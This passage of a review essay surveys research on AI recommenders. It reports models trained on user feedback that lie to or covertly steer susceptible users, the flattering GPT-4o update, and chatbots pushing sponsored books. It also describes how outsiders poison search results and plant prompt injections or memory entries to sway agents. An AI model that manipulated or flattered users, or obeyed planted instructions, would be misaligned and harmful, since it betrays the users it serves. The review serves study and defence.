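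Standard tests did not catch this behaviour. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no worse than before on tests for toxicity and sycophancy, which is the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. It stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect.

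None of these users were real, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four tasks was unrealistic. The largest model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, is small and old by the standards of late 2026. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would with real people.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a milder case that affected real users. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, went out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

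The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, so the case supports the experimental findings of Williams and colleagues but does not confirm them. The case also involved conversation rather than recommendation.

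OpenAI's checks failed much as one would expect from those experiments. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It withdrew the update, which restored the earlier, more balanced behaviour, and said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow such problems to block a launch.

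In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should penalise flattery that people soon tire of. But the two-week example shows that optimising over a longer period also increases the reward for changing the user. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues notes the same irony in recommender companies, which adopted long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait.

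### How persuasive models are in conversation

The largest persuasion experiments test models that argue for an assigned position. They measure how well a conversational recommender could persuade users if its operator wanted it to, but most of them don't involve recommendations.

In the biggest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with a control group. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In a follow-up with an earlier version of GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

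Giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points. This is somewhat reassuring about the intimate profile a personal agent would hold, but the models had only people's views on the issue and some basic demographic and political facts. A profile built up over years might add more.

Packing the conversation with factual claims mattered far more, but it also reduced their accuracy. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a different model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims. Much of the effect may therefore be ordinary persuasion, but someone who can't check 25 claims in nine minutes has little chance to judge them.

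Models can also be more persuasive than campaign advertising. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two surveys with 19,145 people. Conversations with the models raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The video lasted a minute at most, so part of the difference may come from the extra time and attention people gave the conversations. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

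Recommendations are usually meant to get people to do something, so a newer experiment on actions is more relevant here. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14,779 British adults. Talking to a model made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. Providing information was the most effective way to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause.

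The participants in these experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle outside a survey is getting people to engage at all. That obstacle doesn't apply to a recommender that someone already opens every morning.

None of this separates manipulation from persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to do so with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, divided money between two funds, or chose between two food supplements. Some talked to the model, while others read cards that favoured one side. The fund and supplement tasks are closer to recommendation, although the model always defended one of two options.

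In the policy conversations, the researchers counted appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and other manipulative cues. When they told the model to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8% did. Telling the model to manipulate changed more minds about supplements than the hidden goal alone, but no more minds about policy. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor guide to a model's influence, though the phrases are still an affront to the reader.

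*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested frontier models in 13,590 scenarios across six settings, including sales, debate and sorting an inbox. A model that manipulated more than other models in one setting did not reliably do so in another. A good record in political debates is therefore weak evidence that a model will describe products honestly.

### Steering people towards sponsored choices

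*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment that tests recommendation directly. In it, 2,012 regular ebook readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page, and others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers marked a fifth of the books as sponsored at random, so sponsorship was unrelated to quality.

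| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

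Participants named the books they thought were being promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. A book picked at random would be sponsored about 20% of the time.

The models described sponsored books at greater length and tied them to what the reader had said she liked, while giving the others a flat sentence or a warning. They rarely invented facts. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had raised doubts about the alternatives or barely described them. The researchers did not vary these tactics at random, so they can't be sure which ones caused the choices. But a model writing a digest with one sentence per item could easily use the same tactics.

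It is harder to show that the readers were worse off. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% of people in each of the five groups kept their book. After readers learned which books had been sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points among those a model had tried to persuade. Little went wrong in the outcomes, but the process was still a problem because the models exploited readers' trust in what looked like impartial advice, and fewer than a quarter of the readers in the main persuasion group noticed any bias.

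Explicit warning labels did little to help, as the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the label but did not connect it to the way the model was talking. The result is further evidence that openness alone does not prevent manipulation. The five models did not differ significantly, so changing models would not have helped either.

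Leaving out the instruction to persuade made a large difference. With neutral descriptions, the chat led 26.8% of people to a sponsored book, not significantly more than the search page did. This supports the researchers' suggestion that regulators could require companies to keep recommendation separate from selling, and have independent auditors inspect the instructions given to models. The evidence comes from one session with cheap books, and repeated use could make people either more trusting or more suspicious.

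The policy researcher could get much of that separation by running her own agent, with instructions she wrote and none from a sponsor. She would still depend on how the supplier trained the model, and the agent would still read pages written by people with something to sell.

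## Manipulation by outsiders through web content

Someone who wants to push a post up X's feed has to generate engagement, for example by having fake accounts reply to it. With a language-model recommender, anyone whose writing it reads can try to influence its judgement through the text alone. The agent that prepares the policy researcher's digest reads 430,000 tokens each morning, about 95% of them written by other people.

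### Fake reviews, optimised text and planted instructions

The simplest method is to publish ordinary falsehoods, such as a glowing review of a product that doesn't exist. Such a review contains nothing unusual for a filter to detect, and it would mislead a human reader too.

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing and placing text so that AI systems will find it, cite it or recommend what it describes. Typical techniques are adding statistics and quotations, or formatting text as questions and answers. The content may be entirely true. The competition-law scholars Chen and Zhu (2026) argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* ("Clarifying the line between GEO 'optimisation' and 'poisoning'") that a company may legitimately publish true and checkable information, even many times over. They find it harder to judge a company that floods several sites with statements that are each roughly accurate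 but together give a lopsided picture.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides an order in a web page, an email or a comment that a language model will read. This can work because the model receives its instructions and the pages it reads as one continuous text, and it can't reliably tell which parts are commands. The attacker doesn't need to convince the user, who usually never sees the order and so can't judge it.

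Some injections target the notes that an assistant keeps about its user between conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it will treat the company's wish as the user's preference in later conversations. This is especially dangerous for a language-model recommender, because its rankings depend on a stored statement of what the user wants.

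### The FORGE benchmark

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) introduces FORGE, a benchmark that measures how often false but ordinary web content misleads models that recommend products. Luo and Chen ran a web search, mostly in Chinese, for each of 225 real products in 15 categories and saved ten of the resulting pages. In some of these pages, they replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one and changed nothing else. They then gave the ten pages to 12 models and asked for recommendations. With unaltered pages, the invented brand never appeared in 275 checks.

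When Luo and Chen altered the top three pages, the models recommended the invented brand in 42.7% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the most susceptible model. The invented brand took first place in 57% of the answers in which it appeared.

A single altered page led models to recommend a fake product in up to 27% of cases when the page was the first search result, and in 1% to 4% when it ranked second to tenth. Luo and Chen tested six open-weight models and only digital products, which the models generally handled best, so one page might mislead them more often about other kinds of products.

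The average rate varied widely by category. With three altered pages, it was 22.8% for phones and computers and 81.7% for restaurants. Models did worst in categories where, without any search results, they disagreed about which brands to recommend. A model has learned much more about the big phone makers than about noodle shops in Shenzhen, so for the noodle shops it has to rely on the search results. People also need recommendations most in categories without famous names.

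When Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended an invented screen protector, they also added praise that none of the altered pages contained, including a claim about drop tests. Such details may well reassure a user who distrusts a bare brand name.

FORGE has no human comparison group. The altered pages kept real reviewers' words and familiar web addresses, so a person reading the same ten pages might have picked the fake too. The benchmark also starts with the false pages already at the top of the search results, and getting them there is a large part of the work in practice.

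### Getting planted text in front of a model

Liu, Hong and colleagues tested that part on the live web in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). They wrote articles about an invented concept and posted them on nine publishing sites that AI search services often cite. Within a week, eight of ten services had cited the articles. After a service's first citation, an average of 63% of its answers cited the articles, and 32% repeated a distinctive detail from them.

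A topic that people already discussed was much harder to influence. For a question of opinion, only three services cited the articles, and just 3.5% of answers after the first citation repeated a distinctive detail. Liu and colleagues suggest that existing material dilutes new posts, though the topics also differed in other ways.

The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In all five matched comparisons, one article on a frequently cited site appeared in AI answers before its counterpart on a rarely cited one. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to get a result, and a self-hosted blog got none within a week, even with 40 posts.

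An outsider can still manipulate chatbots' answers with just a personal website. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article on his site that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots probably found the page by searching, since a day is too short to retrain them. The journalist's site may have ranked better in search than a new blog would, and there were presumably no competing pages on the subject.

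An outsider can also add text to an existing page instead of creating a new one. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a report. For questions on the same topic, these agents kept returning to the same few Reddit threads and other pages that anyone can add to. The researchers simulated adding about 13 words to the search-result summary of one such page. Three open-source agents then mentioned an invented product or business in 22% to 37% of their reports. The paper's summary gives a range of 38% to 51% because it counts only the runs in which the search returned the altered text.

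These results suggest that a recommender's exposure to manipulation depends on which sources it reads. An agent that searches the web for restaurant tips gives strangers many more chances to manipulate it than one that reads preprint servers and a list of chosen blogs.

### Campaigns outside the laboratory

In March 2026, China's state broadcaster showed on television how outsiders can manipulate chatbot recommendations. An industry insider used software bought openly online to publish AI-written reviews of the Apollo-9, a smartwatch that didn't exist. According to the China Media Project (2026), a popular chatbot was recommending the watch within hours, and several services were doing so three days later. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) puts the number of fake articles at just over ten. Cheng (2026) reports in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*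 that companies had been using such tools to feed promotional articles to AI systems in bulk.

Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to publish 13 posts about an invented research technique on five Chinese sites. The posts all appeared within 28 minutes. An hour later Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. This was a single purchase on a subject nobody else had written about, so it doesn't show how often such campaigns succeed against real competitors.

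Companies also use memory planting. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. All 31 were real businesses, including health and financial services and one security vendor. Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many assistants followed the prompts, which it says varied between products and over time.

Zhang and colleagues report that moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements had noticed attempts to manipulate AI answers through their forums. In a simulation with 460 questions adapted from such forums, altering one page led an agent to recommend a non-existent compound 10% of the time. This rate is lower, but a bad supplement recommendation can do more harm than a bad choice of screen protector.

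There is less evidence on political campaigns. As an example of manipulation outside research, Zhang and colleagues cite an October 2025 Wired report about chatbots repeating sanctioned Russian propaganda. But a chatbot can repeat propaganda because it is widely available, so repetition doesn't establish that anyone planted it for chatbots to find. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study by Mochizuki and colleagues, which found that about 30% of the sources behind AI answers to political questions were user-written. This gives a campaign many opportunities to plant material. But the weak result on opinion topics suggests that a campaign could more easily influence answers about an obscure local candidate or a new rumour than about a long-running national argument.

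### Defences with measured effects

Luo and Chen tested four defences on FORGE with the top three pages altered, and Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of excluding all user-written sites.

| Defence | Effect on fake recommendations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to be wary of unfamiliar brands | Rate rose by 10.5 percentage points | – |
| Allow only brands the model would name without searching | 95% fewer | Lost 68% of genuine recommendations |
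| Allow only brands found in at least four of the ten pages | 90% fewer | Lost 63% of genuine recommendations |
| Put edited publications first and user-written pages last | 17% fewer | No genuine recommendations discarded |
| Exclude eight user-written sites | Removes anything planted there | Report quality fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5 |

The warning backfired most on closed models, adding 44 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate. Luo and Chen think it makes a model focus on an unfamiliar brand it would otherwise have passed over. The two strict filters work, but they limit recommendations to names that are already well known, so they would reject a new restaurant with honest reviews along with a fake one.

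Excluding user-written sites looks better than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They conclude that it degrades the reports, but the measured loss is tiny, and OpenAI's research agent already drew only 0.4% of its citations from such sites. However, their quality score may miss what readers value in first-hand accounts, and the exclusion does nothing about false pages on other sites. The policy researcher could do without Reddit in her digest of papers, but a recommender that excluded everything ordinary people write could hardly replace a social feed. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes a less drastic rule, under which the model uses reliable sources freely, keeps suspicious ones as a fallback and discards the rest.

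Software that looks for unnatural text did poorly at detecting planted passages. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, these passages were more fluent than genuine forum posts, so a filter for strange wording would have removed the genuine posts instead. Comparing whole reports didn't help either, because a report with one false recommendation is otherwise almost the same as a clean one.

Rules against the practice also don't end its effects immediately. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. But when Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after 11 days, Doubao kept citing them until the test ended four days later.

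None of these figures covers prompt injection. Microsoft says it defends against such attacks by filtering known ones, separating the user's instructions from outside text, and letting users inspect and delete stored memories. It also says several reported attacks no longer work on its Copilot assistant, but gives no success rates.

### Whether the threat is worse than today's

Lazar and colleagues concede that no current language model is immune to prompt injection, but argue that it is not clearly a worse threat than today's manipulation. People have long manipulated search engines and feeds. Search engines treat a link to a page partly as a vote for it, so spammers built link farms, groups of websites that exist to link to one another. Behavioural recommenders treat likes and follows in a similar way, which created a market for fake accounts. Fake reviews also mislead people who find them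 without using AI.

Manipulation of existing feeds is getting worse too, and false text that is easy to produce threatens every kind of recommender. OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes how a Hangzhou court ordered two companies to pay 100,000 yuan over tools that wrote fake recommendations for a social media platform.

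If a language-model recommender ignores like counts, buying 10,000 likes no longer achieves anything directly. Link farms remain useful, because an agent that searches the web depends on the search engine's ranking, and in FORGE a single false page did most of its damage when it ranked first. Outsiders can then also influence the result through the page's text.

The user loses the chance to compare. Someone looking at ten search results may notice that only one mentions the Apollo-9, or that its reviewer has no history. If a recommender gives her one name and a confident reason, she won't see those clues unless she opens the sources.

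Lazar and colleagues also hope that letting models compute for longer before answering will make them more robust. FORGE's results are mixed. Step-by-step reasoning made two small models more likely to recommend the fake, by 18 and 9 percentage points. But when open-weight models identified a brand as invented and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they recommended it. Longer reasoning may therefore help only when the model uses it to check the evidence. The hope may be more justified for injected commands, which FORGE didn't test.

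Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that decentralisation, which is central to the proposal, makes policing harder. A platform that finds a network of fake accounts can remove it for everybody. Microsoft could spot memory planting because it saw links in many customers' email. A thousand people running private agents on their own laptops would each see one odd recommendation and have no reason to suspect a campaign. They would need a way to share warnings without sharing their profiles.

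The reply is therefore defensible for fake reviews and optimised text, with the important exception of subjects on which models have little information. It is much weaker for prompt injection, because a conventional ranker can't follow instructions in the posts it ranks and can't act for the user.

### An agent with access to accounts

At worst, a false review gives the policy researcher a bad recommendation. But if her agent carried out instructions hidden in a forum post, it could send messages in her name, follow accounts she has never heard of, or disclose information it has about her sister and her work. Lazar and colleagues mention this danger but don't estimate how often it would happen.

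The harm depends largely on what the agent can do. An agent that can read posts but not write them can't message the user's contacts. It could still leak information if it can open any web address, because a request for a page can carry private data to whoever runs the site. A safer design would fetch pages only from an approved list and let the model that reads them return only scores.

Even then, an instruction hidden in one item could distort the digest. The agent scores items in batches of a hundred, so the instruction could lower the scores of the other 99. Scoring each item separately would prevent this, but the agent would have to reread her statement and record 1,100 times instead of 11. At the prices used earlier, that would raise the cost of the digest from $1.06 to about $5.40, unless the supplier discounts repeated text. The agent should also be unable to edit her statement based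 on anything it reads, since one planted preference there would affect every later digest.

Platforms could make such limits much easier to enforce by offering agents a read-only connection. If LinkedIn refuses, the agent has to sign in through a browser as the researcher and can do anything there that she can. Lazar and colleagues propose this method for getting around uncooperative platforms, but it also gives a hijacked agent the most power.

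## What users are shown when a language model ranks

Even when the pages are honest and the request is sincere, a language model can skew a feed, because it has to select the items that fit best and its selection may favour some political positions or producers over others. The best-known worry of this kind is the filter bubble, a term Eli Pariser popularised in a 2011 book. Critics fear that a system that can infer people's beliefs will confirm them more efficiently than one that only counts clicks. The usual reply is that people can tell a language model to include other views.

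### Reordering YouTube's suggestions

In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had three language models reorder the videos that YouTube suggests beside the one playing. The suggestions came from earlier research, in which automated accounts replayed the viewing records of American adults from October 2021 to December 2022 on YouTube and saved up to 30 suggestions after each video. Ghasemian and colleagues divided the records into overlapping sessions of ten videos and kept those with plenty of political or social content, leaving 9,848 sessions from 97 people.

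For each session, the researchers gave a model short summaries of the ten videos already watched and the 30 suggestions, and had it rank the suggestions. In one prompt, they asked it only to match the person's recent viewing. In a second, they added a few sentences asking it to include "ideologically diverse viewpoints" whenever possible and not to promote conspiratorial or extremist content or misinformation. For comparison, they also sorted the suggestions by how similar their embeddings were to those of the watched videos, a method that uses no instructions.

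The main results use only the 5,965 sessions in which 76 people had been watching right-leaning videos, because there were too few left-leaning sessions for stable estimates. Each number in the table is the chance that a ranking places a video with the stated property above one without it, so 0.5 means no tendency to rank either kind higher. "Like the next video" refers to the suggestion most similar to the video the person watched next.

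| Ranking | Like the next video | Same topic | Same political side | Conspiratorial or extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o-mini, personalise only | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, personalise only | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3.8, personalise only | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
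| GPT-4o-mini, with constraints | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with constraints | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8, with constraints | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

When asked only to personalise, all three models improved relevance and also moved videos from the viewer's own side up the list. This made the top ten modestly less diverse. On the researchers' measure, YouTube's top ten was about as diverse as an even split between 2.8 of the five political categories, compared with about 2.5 for the models' top tens. The models were ranking 30 videos that YouTube had already chosen, and an agent that also chose the candidates could narrow the selection further.

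GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 gave conspiratorial or extreme videos more prominence than YouTube did. With higher positions weighted more heavily, such videos made up 20% of YouTube's top five and 35% of the top five from these two models. GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 27%, not significantly different from YouTube's. But with all three models, the amount of such material in a person's recent viewing predicted the amount in their recommendations more strongly than it did with YouTube's ranking.

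Nobody outside OpenAI can see why Sol behaved differently. When a third prompt explicitly asked for videos matching the viewer's politics, Sol refused 590 of 600 requests, so it may apply similar restrictions even when a prompt doesn't ask for political matching. Greater capability doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3.8 is also recent and promoted such videos.

Sorting by embeddings narrowed the selection about as much as the language models did. The narrowing therefore seems to come from matching people's past viewing closely, so any recommender that learns from behaviour could have the same problem.

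### When topic and politics conflict

In real viewing histories, videos on the same topic often share the same politics, so it is hard to tell whether a model is matching topic or politics. Ghasemian and colleagues separated the two with invented histories. Each covered one topic from one political extreme, and the model had to choose between videos on that topic from the opposite extreme and videos on other topics from the same side.

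On abortion and immigration, the models ranked videos by topic, even though this meant showing people their opponents' views. On elections, they tended to rank them by political leaning instead, probably because election videos also discuss the economy, abortion and immigration, which makes the topic less distinct.

When every candidate video was on the same topic, the models favoured the viewer's side. After a strongly right-wing history on immigration, they ranked strongly right-wing videos above the others 80% to 89% of the time. After a moderately right-wing history, they ranked strongly right-wing videos slightly above moderately right-wing ones on immigration and elections, but below them on abortion. This looks like the start of a rabbit hole on some topics, although the experiment tested only one round of recommendations and involved no real viewers.

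### What the constraints cost

The added sentences telling the models to diversify reversed most of these effects. All three models ranked conspiratorial or extreme videos lower than YouTube did, and their share of the top five fell to between 10% and 15%. Political variety rose to about YouTube's level, which undid the narrowing that personalisation had caused but did not give people a significantly wider range of politics than they had before.

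The constrained models also ranked videos from the viewer's own side slightly below the rest. This may be partly because most of the conspiratorial and extreme videos in the data leaned right, so ranking them lower would also lower videos from the viewer's side.

The constrained rankings were less relevant than those produced by personalisation alone. They kept about an eighth to two-fifths of the models' improvement in finding videos like the next one watched, and about half of the improvement in matching the topic. Ghasemian and colleagues emphasise that the constrained rankings still matched or slightly beat YouTube's on both measures.

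That comparison favors the constrained models, because YouTube isn't trying to find videos with similar content. In the 106 sessions where the 30 suggestions included the video the person watched next, YouTube scored 0.70 at ranking that video above the others, and the constrained reranker scored 0.59. These sessions came from only 18 people, the uncertainty ranges overlap, and YouTube's promotion of a video may have led people to watch it. Still, the results give reason to doubt that the constrained models would serve users as well as their current feed does.

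The labels are another weakness. GPT-4o-mini labeled videos as conspiratorial or extreme, and human reviewers disagreed with 38% of its flags in a test set. Agreement among the reviewers was also only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages for the top five are therefore rough, though unreliable labels are unlikely to explain why the two prompts had opposite effects.

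No real person saw the reordered lists, so the study can't show whether viewers would have clicked on different videos or changed their minds. The models also worked from viewing histories, whereas Lazar and colleagues want recommenders to work from written statements. A statement such as "explain the new immigration bill to me" may not reveal which side the user is on.

### Moving hostile posts on X

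*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on X that tested how a language model's ranking affects people's feelings. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their "For You" feeds in real time.

A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension acted on posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes, which made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw. After leaving feeds unchanged for three days, it moved these posts far down some participants' feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it added more such posts, taken from other participants'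 feeds and chosen to fit the reader's politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed.

| Compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts (727 people) | More hostile posts (529 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to such posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
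| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Piccardi and colleagues equate the changes in the later survey with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But that survey took place the day after the experiment ended, and the intervals for both changes come close to zero. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable by then. Surprisingly, a 23% rise in exposure had about as much effect as a 91% fall. The added posts may have been more provocative because they matched readers' politics, or the similarity may be a coincidence, since the estimates are imprecise.

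The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues suggests that such effects can last longer than a week. But reducing like-minded content on Facebook did not detectably change attitudes. The experiments differed in platform, year and method, but together they suggest that how people talk about their opponents matters more than which side a post comes from.

The changes had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. The rate of likes was 4.15% among people who saw fewer hostile posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a small loss that would matter to a company.

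Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they had not removed any posts because they were wary of censorship concerns. Participants could still find the demoted posts by scrolling far enough, but they saw 91% fewer of them. About three-quarters of all participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The participants had agreed to take part in an experiment, but a platform could make the same change without asking anyone.

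### What models choose without a user

Rankings also reflect the model's own preferences, most clearly when it has no information about the user. In 5,400 trials using six prompts, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization by Default*, gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 100 random posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the top ten. The models received only the text, without authors' names or like counts.

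The models favoured polarising posts under nearly all the prompts. On a polarisation scale from 0 to 1, the posts they selected scored 0.21 higher on average than the full set when the prompt was "Rank these posts". The difference was 0.15 when the models were asked for informative posts and 0.23 when they were asked for controversial ones. They selected less polarising posts when asked for popular posts than when asked for engaging ones.

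The polarisation score may partly measure whether a post is about the news. News and social concerns accounted for 45% of the X posts, 78% of the Bluesky posts and 82% of the Reddit posts, and the average polarisation scores were 0.45, 0.80 and 0.82 respectively. The models also chose news more often, and posts about daily life less often, than their share of the set would predict. So the models could have selected some polarising posts because they were about news. Favouring news would still be a problem for the policy researcher, who wants to hear from her sister as well as read about AI. Her statement names her sister, but users who wrote nothing about friends might see fewer of their friends' posts.

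On X, the models selected posts by left-leaning authors more often than those authors' share of the posts would predict, whichever company's model or prompt the researchers used. The slant was small, as political leaning explained about 1% of the variation in what the models selected. Other language models had guessed the authors' politics from their profiles and posts, which adds some error. The ranking models were not shown authors' names, so their selections must have depended on something in the text, such as its topic or style, and hiding names would not help. X's own ranking favoured conservative posts in the 2023 experiment, so replacing it with a language model might exchange one political slant for another.

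Evidence on other groups is patchier. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, describes a common test in which researchers change the gender or age in a request and compare the lists. The recommendations often differ, but this doesn't prove unfair treatment, since two groups may want different things. A better test is whether one group gets recommendations that are less useful to them, but that requires knowing what people want, which is hard to learn from clicks or surveys.

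Leaving out gender and age does not solve the problem either, because a model can guess them from a user's name or writing style. A long written statement gives the model more evidence for these guesses than a list of topics does.

The best-documented bias affecting producers favours items that are already popular. A language model's training text contains far more about a bestseller than about a first novel, and the bestseller also appears more often in the purchase data used to train some recommenders. Ma and colleagues found few studies of bias related to producers' gender or ethnicity, partly because datasets rarely record these, so such bias may exist despite the lack of evidence. They add that correcting for popularity can sometimes make recommendations both fairer to small producers and more useful to users.

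### Recommendations that become training data

When people watch what a recommender suggests and it then trains on what they watched, its mistakes can carry over into its next version. In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) simulated this loop, starting from real records of films, books and local businesses. In each of five rounds, the system recommended items, the simulation added them all to users' histories as if people had consumed them, and the system trained on the updated histories.

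The researchers tested a language model in three ways: inventing likely choices for items nobody had rated yet, writing user profiles, and making recommendations directly.

The profiles contained errors from the start. GPT-4o got people's occupation wrong 93% of the time, their age group 74% and their gender 25% when working from their film histories. It described many of them as film critics, although the dataset has no such category. Nobody could reliably infer a person's job from the films they rate, but the system used these guesses as training data, and the error rates for occupation stayed as high in later rounds.

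Of the items suggested by the model that recommended directly, 4% of films, 7% of books and 13% of businesses did not exist. Inventing choices and writing profiles each shifted recommendations towards popular items in all three datasets, and in the combined results this shift grew over the five rounds. The model that recommended directly did not favour popular items more than users did, perhaps because its invented titles made its lists look more varied.

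Park and colleagues also looked for signs that the model was relying on its own earlier recommendations. For 86% to 92% of users, the most heavily weighted item in their history was one the model had recommended in an earlier round. When the researchers replaced half of the added items with users' real choices, the share fell to between 45% and 65%.

These figures do not show that the model prefers its own recommendations. If it simply paid most attention to recent items, the share would be close to 100% when all the recent items were recommendations and about 50% when half were, and the observed shares are not far from that. The test also used items a model had chosen, not text it had written, so it does not show whether rankers favour machine-written articles over human ones. Pagan and colleagues found that models prefer posts with longer words, which might help text that people have polished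 with a chatbot, but they did not distinguish such text from the rest.

In the film data, the recommending model found up to 6% fewer of the right items by the fifth round when it learned only from its own recommendations, and 24% more when half of the new data came from real choices. The model was small and dated from 2022, and no real audience accepts everything it is offered, so these numbers don't predict what would happen on a platform. They still suggest that a recommender should distinguish what it showed people from what they chose for themselves.

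A personal agent can create the same loop without retraining. If the policy researcher's agent treated its past digests as evidence of her tastes, a few early papers on one topic could lead it to include more of them each week. Letting only her own words and choices change her profile would be safer, although her choices would still depend on what the agent had shown her.

### How far the filter-bubble objection holds

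The objection is that personalised ranking narrows what people see and that this narrowing harms them or society. The YouTube study supports the first claim for recommenders that match past behaviour and have no other instructions. The experiments on Facebook and YouTube provide little support for the second.

The objection is more convincing when applied to people who already watch conspiratorial videos, because a recommender that closely matches their recent viewing may remove some of the variety that YouTube's ranking provides.

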